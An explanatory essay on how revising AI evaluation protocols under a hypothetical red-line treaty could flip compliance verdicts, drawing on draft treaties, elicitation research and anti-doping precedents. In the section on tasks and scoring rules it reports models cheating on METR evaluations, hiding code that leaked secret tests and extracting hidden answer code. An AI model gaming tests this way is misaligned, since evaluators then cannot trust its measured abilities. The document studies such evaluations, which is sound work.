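# When revising an AI testing protocol changes the red line it enforces

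## What is an AI testing protocol, and who may change it?

An AI testing protocol is a written procedure for finding out what an AI model can do. It specifies the tasks, the tools and time the model gets, the number of attempts allowed and how testers score the answers. AI companies and government institutes run these tests before many new models go on sale. A protocol gains legal weight when states annex it to an agreement on red lines, which are limits on what AI systems may be able to do or be used for that the states agree not to cross. The test result then determines whether a model complies with the agreement.

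Testing methods change quickly, so a protocol written into a treaty would soon be out of date. Drafters therefore tend to create a technical body of experts with the power to update the protocol. But a revised protocol can reveal abilities that the old one missed, and a model that complied last year may then be in breach, although nobody has altered the model or the treaty. Experts can handle a revision alone if it only improves a measurement, but the states bound by the agreement may expect a say in one that moves the limit.

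Versions of this problem have arisen under arms control and environmental treaties. It is still hypothetical for AI, because no states are publicly known to have concluded a binding agreement with an annexed testing protocol. The most concrete texts are two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting superintelligence development.

### Prohibition, threshold and protocol

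An agreement of this type has three layers. The top layer is the prohibition, the sentence in the treaty that governments sign and parliaments ratify. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of how such sentences might read. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another is that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Most of the red lines concern what a system can do, but the one on power seeking concerns what it does.

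An inspector could not apply these sentences as written, because they do not define how large a loss is serious or how much help is substantial compared with what a person could find in a library. The scientists recognized this and called for methods to make the red lines testable before any system came close to crossing them. They also wanted testing to "keep pace with rapid AI development", so they expected the tests to change, but they did not specify in their statement who would change them.

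The threshold makes the prohibition checkable by setting the test score at or above which a model counts as over the red line, for instance success on half of a fixed set of hacking tasks. The testing protocol, in the annex, is the procedure for obtaining the score. Comparing the model's score with the threshold produces a verdict on whether the model is compliant or in breach.

In symbols, let s(m, P) be the score that model m obtains under protocol P, and let T be the threshold. The model is over the line when

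s(m, P) ≥ T.

The verdict depends on m, P and T. The prohibition explains why the inequality matters but is not a term in it. A treaty that makes T hard to change but leaves P easy to revise protects only one of the two quantities that the negotiators control.

A model's score depends on the testing protocol because protocols differ in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. Testers can write better prompts, allow more computing time or more attempts, or give the model some extra training. They can also add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. Under the original protocol, the model gets one attempt at each task and no tools, and it solves 30. The technical body then adopts a protocol that supplies a scaffold and allows ten attempts,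 and the same model solves 60. It now exceeds the threshold, although the model, the threshold and the red line's text are unchanged. Real effects vary widely between models and tasks, and some are small.

A state that favours the new protocol can argue that the model had the ability all along and the old test missed it. The state where the developer is based can answer that it accepted the limit as the annex then measured it, and that it must now withdraw a product it was entitled to keep. A revision that allowed fewer attempts or weaker tools would instead bring a breaching model back into compliance, so states that want strict limits have as much reason to watch the annex as states that want to protect their industry.

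### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary on each of its fifteen articles. The drafters, from MIRI's technical governance team, offer the treaty as an illustration and describe its numbers as best guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. An Executive Council, with only those two countries as initial members, would make political decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and write the detailed rules, under a Director-General whom the Council would appoint and could recall.

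The red line in Article I is based on ability. No party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that ability directly, and the draft contains no such test. In practice, the draft relies on a limit in Article IV on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10^23.

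Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit what the trained system can do. But they want to stop dangerous models from being created at all, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They use compute as a stand-in because inspectors can check it beforehand.

The legal limit on training operations is a proxy for a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. By one cited estimate, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the legal maximum would match the ability of a model that takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train today, more than double the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training. Articles III, XIII and XIV also contain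 several rules for changing the limits and the methods, and the differences between these rules are more important than they first appear.

Article III(4)(d) covers changes to "technical definitions and safeguard protocols". The technical body proposes these changes through the Director-General where the articles on training, chips and verification call for them. Ordinarily, either member of the Executive Council can veto such a change. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus, which requires both Washington and Beijing to agree.

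An urgent change therefore lapses if the Council does nothing, while an ordinary one seems to stand. The status of an ordinary change is unclear because the technical body "proposes" changes under Article III but "may change" definitions and methods, subject to veto, under Article XIV. A negotiated text would have to settle whether an ordinary change takes effect before the Council has looked at it.

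Under Article XIII, the technical body may require evaluations of any model trained under the agreement within the compute limits. It chooses the methods and may update them. The article sets no criteria or notice period for updates and requires no vote, and the only check is each Council member's general power to veto the technical body's decisions. The drafters clearly had elicitation in mind. They write in the commentary that the technical body has reason to follow progress in it, since new prompting methods might "cause an old AI to perform much better on some critical evaluation metric".

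The results of these tests "inform" whether the thresholds need revision, but they do not by themselves put anyone in breach. Suppose a company trains a model with approval at 5 × 10^23 operations, and a year later the technical body finds a prompting method that makes the model far better at some dangerous task. The Director-General might lower the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 at once, and the change would become permanent with American and Chinese approval. New training runs above the lower ceiling would be illegal. The company's existing model would stay lawful under Article IV, which regulates the act of training, because better prompting adds no training operations. The new method would change the law only for future models, unless the existing model was found to be a superintelligence, which would bring in Article I.

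If monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour during a run, the technical body can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. This is the closest the draft comes to having a test result determine what happens. The pause is still a precaution, though, and the state hosting the run has not broken any obligation as long as it obeys.

The limits can also apply to the testers' own methods. Extra training to elicit a model's capabilities counts as a training run, so a thorough evaluation that uses more than 10^22 operations would need reporting and approval like any other run. The technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, again subject to veto.

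Article XIV separates revisions to the treaty's working details from amendments to the treaty itself. The technical body may change "specific definitions and implementation methods", but "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles or to the governance structure require an amendment. Under this wording, the technical body may make almost any change to a testing method, however many models it would affect, because a stricter test serves the same purpose as the one it replaces.

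This does little harm with a compute limit. The arrangement would work quite differently if negotiators kept it but replaced the compute limit with a limit on test scores, which red lines about ability require. The technical body could then make a lasting change more easily by revising the protocol than by lowering the threshold. The invented model from earlier solves 30 of 100 tasks under the original protocol, against a threshold of 50. The technical body could put it in breach by lowering the threshold to 25 or by adopting the protocol under which it solves 60, with the same effect on the developer. The lower threshold, adopted as an urgent measure, would expire after thirty days unless both Council members approved it, whereas the new protocol would have no expiry date and would stand until one of them objected.

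States outside the Council have even less protection. Under Article XIII, the technical body may, but need not, tell their officials which tests it runs and give them a summary of the results. The United States and China receive everything the body collects. States outside the Council also have no vote on amendments, which take effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". They may send in recommendations, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. According to the commentary, major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", a stricter requirement than the article itself sets.

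A small party that objected to a new rule could not easily avoid it by withdrawing. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, and must surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains subject to what the draft calls protective actions, which can include military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power. They argue that limiting the number of states that must agree to a change keeps the agreement flexible in a fast-moving field, and that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers anyway. They also rely on the veto, which protects the two countries that hold it, to guard against "overzealous actors" who might impose misguided restrictions.

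### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website carries another draft treaty. Most of the definitions in the treaty's Article II match those of Scher and colleagues nearly word for word, but the revision rules in its Article XIV differ a great deal.

Here any state party may propose an amendment. A third of the parties must support considering it, and it passes only if no party votes against it and all of them accept it. A proposal can pass more quickly if the Executive Council recommends it, because it then counts as approved unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

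Every state can therefore veto a change, but the quicker procedure does not require each state to agree through its own treaty-making process. A government that misses the deadline to object, whether through oversight or because its parliament has not yet debated the proposal, is bound by the change. Many treaties have a simplified procedure in which silence or a vote replaces ratification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has one for administrative and technical changes. These procedures usually apply to annexes, but the book's treaty also allows silent approval of changes to its main text.

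Under the book's treaty, the agency's Technical Secretariat can change definitions and implementation methods without an amendment if a majority of the Executive Council approves. If technical experts want a tougher testing method, a major AI power on the Council can be outvoted and have to accept it, although it could have blocked an amendment alone. Under the text by Scher and colleagues, no vote takes place, but the United States or China can block the method alone.

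In the book's treaty, whether an objecting state can prevent a change depends on how the change is classified. A majority that wants a stricter test therefore has good reason to call it an implementation method, while a state whose model would fail the test would want to call it a fundamental revision. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, whether a new protocol counts as technical or as an amendment matters little to most states, because they have no vote in either case, and the two Council members can block both. States will have more reason to dispute which changes are amendments when a treaty gives each of them more say over amendments.

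The book's treaty also lets some of the broader terms change. The agency's work may elaborate and modify the definition of "dangerous AI activities", and the other draft has a similar clause. A footnote to the definitions puts one of the limits at twice the level that the book calls clearly safe, and cites three later articles that provide for changing the limits over time.

### Where diplomacy stands

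No government has adopted either draft, and official talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

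An exchange of practices is useful groundwork for a common protocol, because each side would learn how hard the other tries to draw out its models' abilities. But it doesn't commit either side to a shared test or threshold, or set consequences for any result.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. VOA also quotes Trump as declaring that the United States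 opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a technical body with power over American models hard to imagine for now.

The most specific result of the summit concerns military use. Bessent said the two sides agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In the terms used above, it is a prohibition with no rules for applying it. The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November.

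None of these statements binds either state. The two presidents could next add to them at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

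## How much can a new method change the result for the same model?

A technical body can change at least seven parts of a testing protocol: the tasks, the scaffold, the compute budget, the number of attempts, any extra training that testers give the model, the scoring rule that determines what counts as a success, and the statistical model that turns hundreds of successes and failures into one number. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured the effect of most of these changes on leading models. Some changes moved the result by less than a percentage point, while one change to the scoring rule moved it by a factor of more than twenty.

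These tests show how far a new method can move the same model's score, which matters to a treaty whenever that score lies near the threshold. The researchers ran them to study the models or to inform decisions about releasing them. None of the tests decided whether a model complied with a law, and many did not measure a dangerous ability.

Several of the results use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two hours, however long the model takes. METR publishes its current time horizon estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

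### Scaffold

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each. GAIA is a set of questions for AI assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting until it has an answer. The second scaffold divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out. Starace used the same questions, scoring program and number of attempts (three per question) throughout, and left the models' extended reasoning mode off.

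On the 86 harder questions the models scored as follows, with crashed runs counted as wrong:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Replacing ReAct with the planner, actor and rater raised Opus's score by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by less than 2. Planning first raised Gemini's score by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 9. If a treaty set the limit at 65% and the technical body replaced ReAct with either of the other scaffolds, Opus would go from compliance to breach, and the verdict on the other four models would stay the same. Anthropic's home government could see such a revision as aimed at one company.

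The result also depends on how crashed runs are counted. A software fault on Anthropic's side ended many of its models' runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Excluding those runs, Opus scores 84% with the planner, actor and rater, 28 points above its ReAct score. Sonnet rises to about 74% and would cross the invented line too.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held within Anthropic's family on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable of the three models, gained the most. Unlike the other two scaffolds, ReAct had no text editor and used a web browser instead of a search function, so some of its deficit may come from the tools. The other two shared a tool set, but their scores still differed by 20 points for Haiku and 11 for Gemini, in opposite directions.

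A developer's own scaffold does not necessarily raise its model's score. METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, and compared the results with those from its general-purpose scaffolds. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled its data repeatedly to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%.

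In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though the two sets of tasks differed slightly. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different way of working. A technical body that adopted the developer's scaffold to make its test more demanding could instead make it easier to pass.

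Published results often leave out the settings that produced them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on. A technical body would struggle to use papers that omit such settings to estimate the effect of a revision before adopting it.

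### Compute budget and number of attempts

Testers usually cap the computing a model may use on a task, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it would have solved it with more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of raising the cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same scaffold and far larger token budgets than usual, and let each model submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right.

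| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | New budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
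| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains are averages across the models. The two columns overlap because a model with more tokens also has room for more answers. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The effect of a revision therefore depends on how tight the old limit was. If a treaty began with a small budget to save money, scores would jump when the budget was later raised.

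Hacking tests come closer to what a red line would cover, and a larger token budget changed their results substantially. AISI estimated 80% time horizons, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, on its own hacking tasks. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase in budget raised the estimate for a current frontier model from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a treaty set an eight-hour limit, that frontier model would comply on the smaller budget and breach the limit on the larger one.

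Long tasks use more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In another set of tests, on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI measured gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and saw no sign of them levelling off.

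A larger token budget also makes models seem to approach a threshold faster, because newer models make better use of extra computing than older ones. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. States that had planned around the slower trend would see models reach the red line sooner than they expected.

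Extra computing does not improve scores on every test, even within computer security. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but produced no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on BOTS v1 at a lower cost than some weaker runs. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, and a budget four times larger barely changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

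McFadyen and colleagues caution that when extra tokens don't improve a model's result, the protocol may be the reason, because another scaffold or another way of using the tokens might have produced a gain. They also used deliberately simple methods, so their numbers are a lower bound. They think tests with large budgets indicate what well-funded actors could do with a model, and tests with small budgets indicate what people with little money could do. Negotiators who fix a budget therefore also decide which kind of misuse the red line covers. AISI expects token prices to fall, which would let more people afford attacks that are expensive today.

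Attempts are a separate choice. Testers can run a model several times on each task and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 runs. According to *CT0* (2026), the Cybench scores in OpenAI's documents for its GPT-5 series are estimates of the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, based on 16 runs. Such a score is a reasonable upper bound for judging risk, but it is not comparable with the score from a single attempt on a fixed budget.

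Real models gain less than the formula suggests, because their successes cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. Counting the best of many runs would lift its score on these tasks from roughly a half to roughly two-thirds. The score could go higher only if more runs solved some of the tasks GPT-5 had always failed.

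Telling the model whether each attempt was right can also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, the feedback made little difference. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic for someone following a model's advice in a laboratory, who may wait weeks to find out.

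### Extra training by the testers

A model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out, and ordinary prompting may not bring out the ability. Testers can get around this by training the model further on the kind of task they want to measure. A well-known case is from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges in a coding environment.

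The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its own "High" risk level in both fields. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This is one of the few cases where testers compared the results of heavy elicitation with a threshold that had consequences, although the threshold was a company's and the extra training did not change the verdict.

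The study gives a worst case only for the effort OpenAI made, and a team with more data, time or computing power might have got further. A technical body could do this kind of training on a private model only with the developer's cooperation, so a revision that required such training would be hard to apply equally to every company.

### Tasks and scoring rule

METR (2026) revised its task set in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks on which models could easily cheat. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

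If a treaty had set the limit at three hours, this maintenance work would have put GPT-5 in breach. Opus 4.5 was already over the limit. METR had also switched testing software, but it checked that change separately and found a small effect. Chance played a part as well. The new estimate for GPT-5 falls within METR's margin of error on the old tasks, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Even so, GPT-5's status would have changed under a treaty that used the central estimate.

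Dropping tasks for a good reason can change a model's result a lot. Models may have seen public tasks during training, so a technical body might decide to use only private ones. When METR (2026) did this, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores were legitimate.

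Testers must also decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR counted those 14 as failures, which gave the headline figure of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting them as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Keeping them as failures but removing seven flawed tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes, almost twice the headline figure.

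With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the choice of rule overwhelmed the measurement. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR reported three estimates, and a hypothetical red line at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would give these verdicts:

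| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Compliant |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | In breach |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | In breach |

All three verdicts come from the same runs of the same model. A protocol would also have to specify which part of the interval to compare with the limit. If the technical body could declare a breach only when the lower end reached 40 hours, then with the cheating attempts excluded, Sol would be compliant. If it could declare one when the upper end reached 40 hours, Sol would be at the limit even with every cheating attempt counted as a failure.

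METR usually counts cheating as failure because the model has not done the task. That suits a measure of software skill. But for a red line on hacking, a state could argue that a model able to break into the testing environment has shown the ability the line should limit. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so even editing a prompt might change the result.

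METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Its tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours, which rules out a real 40-hour test for now. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. A treaty body that had to give a verdict would need a rule for cases in which the test produces no usable score.

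Scoring rules affect results even without cheating. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer in the run was right. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Statistical model

A time horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to a model's results. The curve gives the probability p that a model completes a task which takes a person time t:

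p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results.

Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure also contained a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR calls this a mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. The models' successes and failures stayed the same. If a treaty had set the limit at ten hours, this correction alone could have moved a model with an uncorrected estimate of twelve hours from breach to compliance.

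METR then tried other curves that seemed just as reasonable, and they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Results can be odd near the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though that record is strictly better than the real one. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the procedure could fit a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

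The 80% horizon rose instead, nearly doubling to over two hours. In METR's model it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve raises it for any given h. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1. Some of the alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. A state that wanted a strict test would therefore favour the steeper curve if the treaty used 80% horizons and oppose it if the treaty used 50% horizons.

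Errors in the human times add uncertainty, because people took or estimated very different times for the same task. METR thinks that allowing for this might cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but puts little weight on the exact figure. Most of these alternatives give results within METR's published margin of error, which often extends by a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, that margin includes horizons both above and below a ten-hour limit.

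## Does the protocol measure the red line or define it?

When a new protocol puts an old model in breach, the developer's government will ask whether the model was over the line all along. The answer depends on what the states agreed to ban.

If the states banned an ability, the protocol is an instrument for detecting it, and a better instrument finds breaches that already existed. This limit is method-independent, because the ability exists whatever test people use. If the states instead banned a score on a stated test, the limit is method-defined. It has no meaning apart from the test, so changing the test changes the rule.

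The choice between these readings determines when a breach began. Suppose a model passes its test in January, and a revised protocol puts it over the threshold in December. If the limit is method-independent, the January result was wrong, and the state has unknowingly been in breach for eleven months. If the limit is method-defined, the January result was right and the breach began in December. The choice also affects who may make the change, because the states gave the technical body the job of correcting its instruments but kept the job of writing new rules for themselves.

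### Old samples and better laboratories

Anti-doping rules come close to setting a limit that doesn't depend on the test method. Nesta Carter won gold with Jamaica's sprint relay team at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Beijing laboratory tested his urine within days and found nothing. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) kept the sample, and in 2016 a Lausanne laboratory retested it and found the stimulant methylhexaneamine. The IOC disqualified the whole team, and Carter appealed. In *CAS 2017/A/4984 Nesta Carter v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2018), the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected his arguments and held that a violation depends on whether a substance is present, whether or not a particular laboratory detects it at a particular time. The first test therefore did not restrict what a later test could look for, even if the Beijing laboratory could have found the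 substance with the science of its day.

The rules did limit re-testing. The IOC had eight years to act, and it sought no penalty beyond the loss of the result and the medals. The substance also had to be banned in 2008. That year's list did not name methylhexaneamine, but it prohibited stimulants similar in structure or effect to the listed ones, and the panel found this was enough.

Steroid cases show how many verdicts a better test can change. Laboratories test urine for metabolites, the compounds a steroid breaks down into in the body. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, the Russian chemists Grigory Rodchenkov and Tim Sobolevsky found a way to detect the steroid turinabol for up to six months after the last dose, while earlier tests could detect it for only a few days. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and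 colleagues, 2021) reports that when laboratories re-tested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics for long-lasting metabolites, they found violations by 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists. In 58 of these cases the drug was turinabol or another steroid, stanozolol.

The London Games had looked fairly clean. Wassong (2026), in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*, reports 11 positive results from 4,005 urine and 1,057 blood samples, as of 2013. Re-tests later caught 36 weightlifters from those Games alone. Weightlifting's world federation also announced one-year suspensions for nine member federations with three or more re-test violations. Sporting bodies treated all this as enforcement of the existing ban.

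The cases also show that the people who design tests know early whom those tests will catch. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) concluded that Rodchenkov knew re-tests could soon expose the drugs Russian coaches were supplying. An expert on an AI treaty's technical body could similarly foresee which companies' models a revision would put in breach.

Changes to the rule for reading a result can also count as refinements. WADA had issued new criteria for using an established test to recognise newer forms of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. In a case involving a cross-country skier, *CAS 2010/A/2041 Y. v. Fédération Internationale de Ski (FIS)* (2010), the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that applying these criteria did not require validating the method again.

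Yet the ban on doping has sometimes depended on the test. In 1938 the IOC's members condemned drugs and artificial stimulants "of any kind" without listing any. The IOC's medical commission added steroids to its list only after it had introduced tests for them at the 1976 Montreal Games. Wassong quotes the sociologist Marcel Reinold, who argues that such lists turned doping into a technical construct, a matter of biochemical parameters.

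Testosterone is a harder case than turinabol because the body makes its own, so a laboratory has to judge how much is too much to be natural. LawInSport's *Anti-doping* reports that in 2019 the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the first violations based on steroid levels in blood serum. Experts judged that the two Ukrainian athletes' bodies could not have produced their testosterone levels unaided. Using blood was a new way to enforce an old ban, but the verdict also depended on where the experts set the upper limit of normal. AI tests that turn a range of scores into a yes or no resemble this case more than the turinabol one.

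### Tests that define what they measure

Food law has an official category for method-defined limits. The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards that governments rely on in trade. Its Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* divides the tests that accompany these standards into four types. A Type I or "defining" method produces a value that exists only in terms of that method. In loss on drying, for example, an analyst weighs a sample, heats it in a set way, weighs it again and reports the weight lost. A hotter oven may drive off more and give a different figure, and neither figure would be wrong.

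Whether a test is a defining method depends on what the drafters choose to measure. The Codex classes "salt in brine by density" as a defining method, and anything else dissolved in the brine can also change its density. But analysts can measure chloride, one of the two components of table salt, directly. The Codex has a reference method for chloride (Type II), which it recommends for disputes, and approved alternatives (Type III). It expects alternatives to agree on whether a food complies. Type IV covers methods without enough validation data, and many current AI evaluations would probably belong there.

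The type determines how freely a laboratory can change its method. For Types II and III, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Appendix III. Amendments to the Procedural Manual* allows a committee to set performance criteria instead of naming a method. Laboratories can then use any method that meets the criteria. A food provision normally has only one defining method, with no reference or alternative method. To replace it, a Codex committee proposes a new method, the committee on methods reviews it and sets a timetable, and the full Commission must adopt it. The new method takes over on a fixed date.

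These steps do not include recalculating the limit. If a new drying method drove off more moisture and the committee kept the old maximum, some foods that used to comply would fail. But the Codex labels the method in advance as a defining one, so governments know that replacing it can change what the limit means. Negotiators of an AI agreement could label their tests the same way.

### Why AI ability fits neither reading neatly

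A trained AI model is like a stored urine sample in that its weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same, so testers can return to them years later with better methods. However, a method invented in 2016 can't change what was in an athlete's urine in 2008, while giving an AI model better tools changes what it can do.

A little notation makes the difference precise. As before, s(m, P) is the score of model m under protocol P. Let Π(t) be the set of all protocols that someone could run with the tools and knowledge of time t. The model's ability at that time is the best score that any of them produces:

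c(m, t) = max s(m, P), over all P in Π(t).

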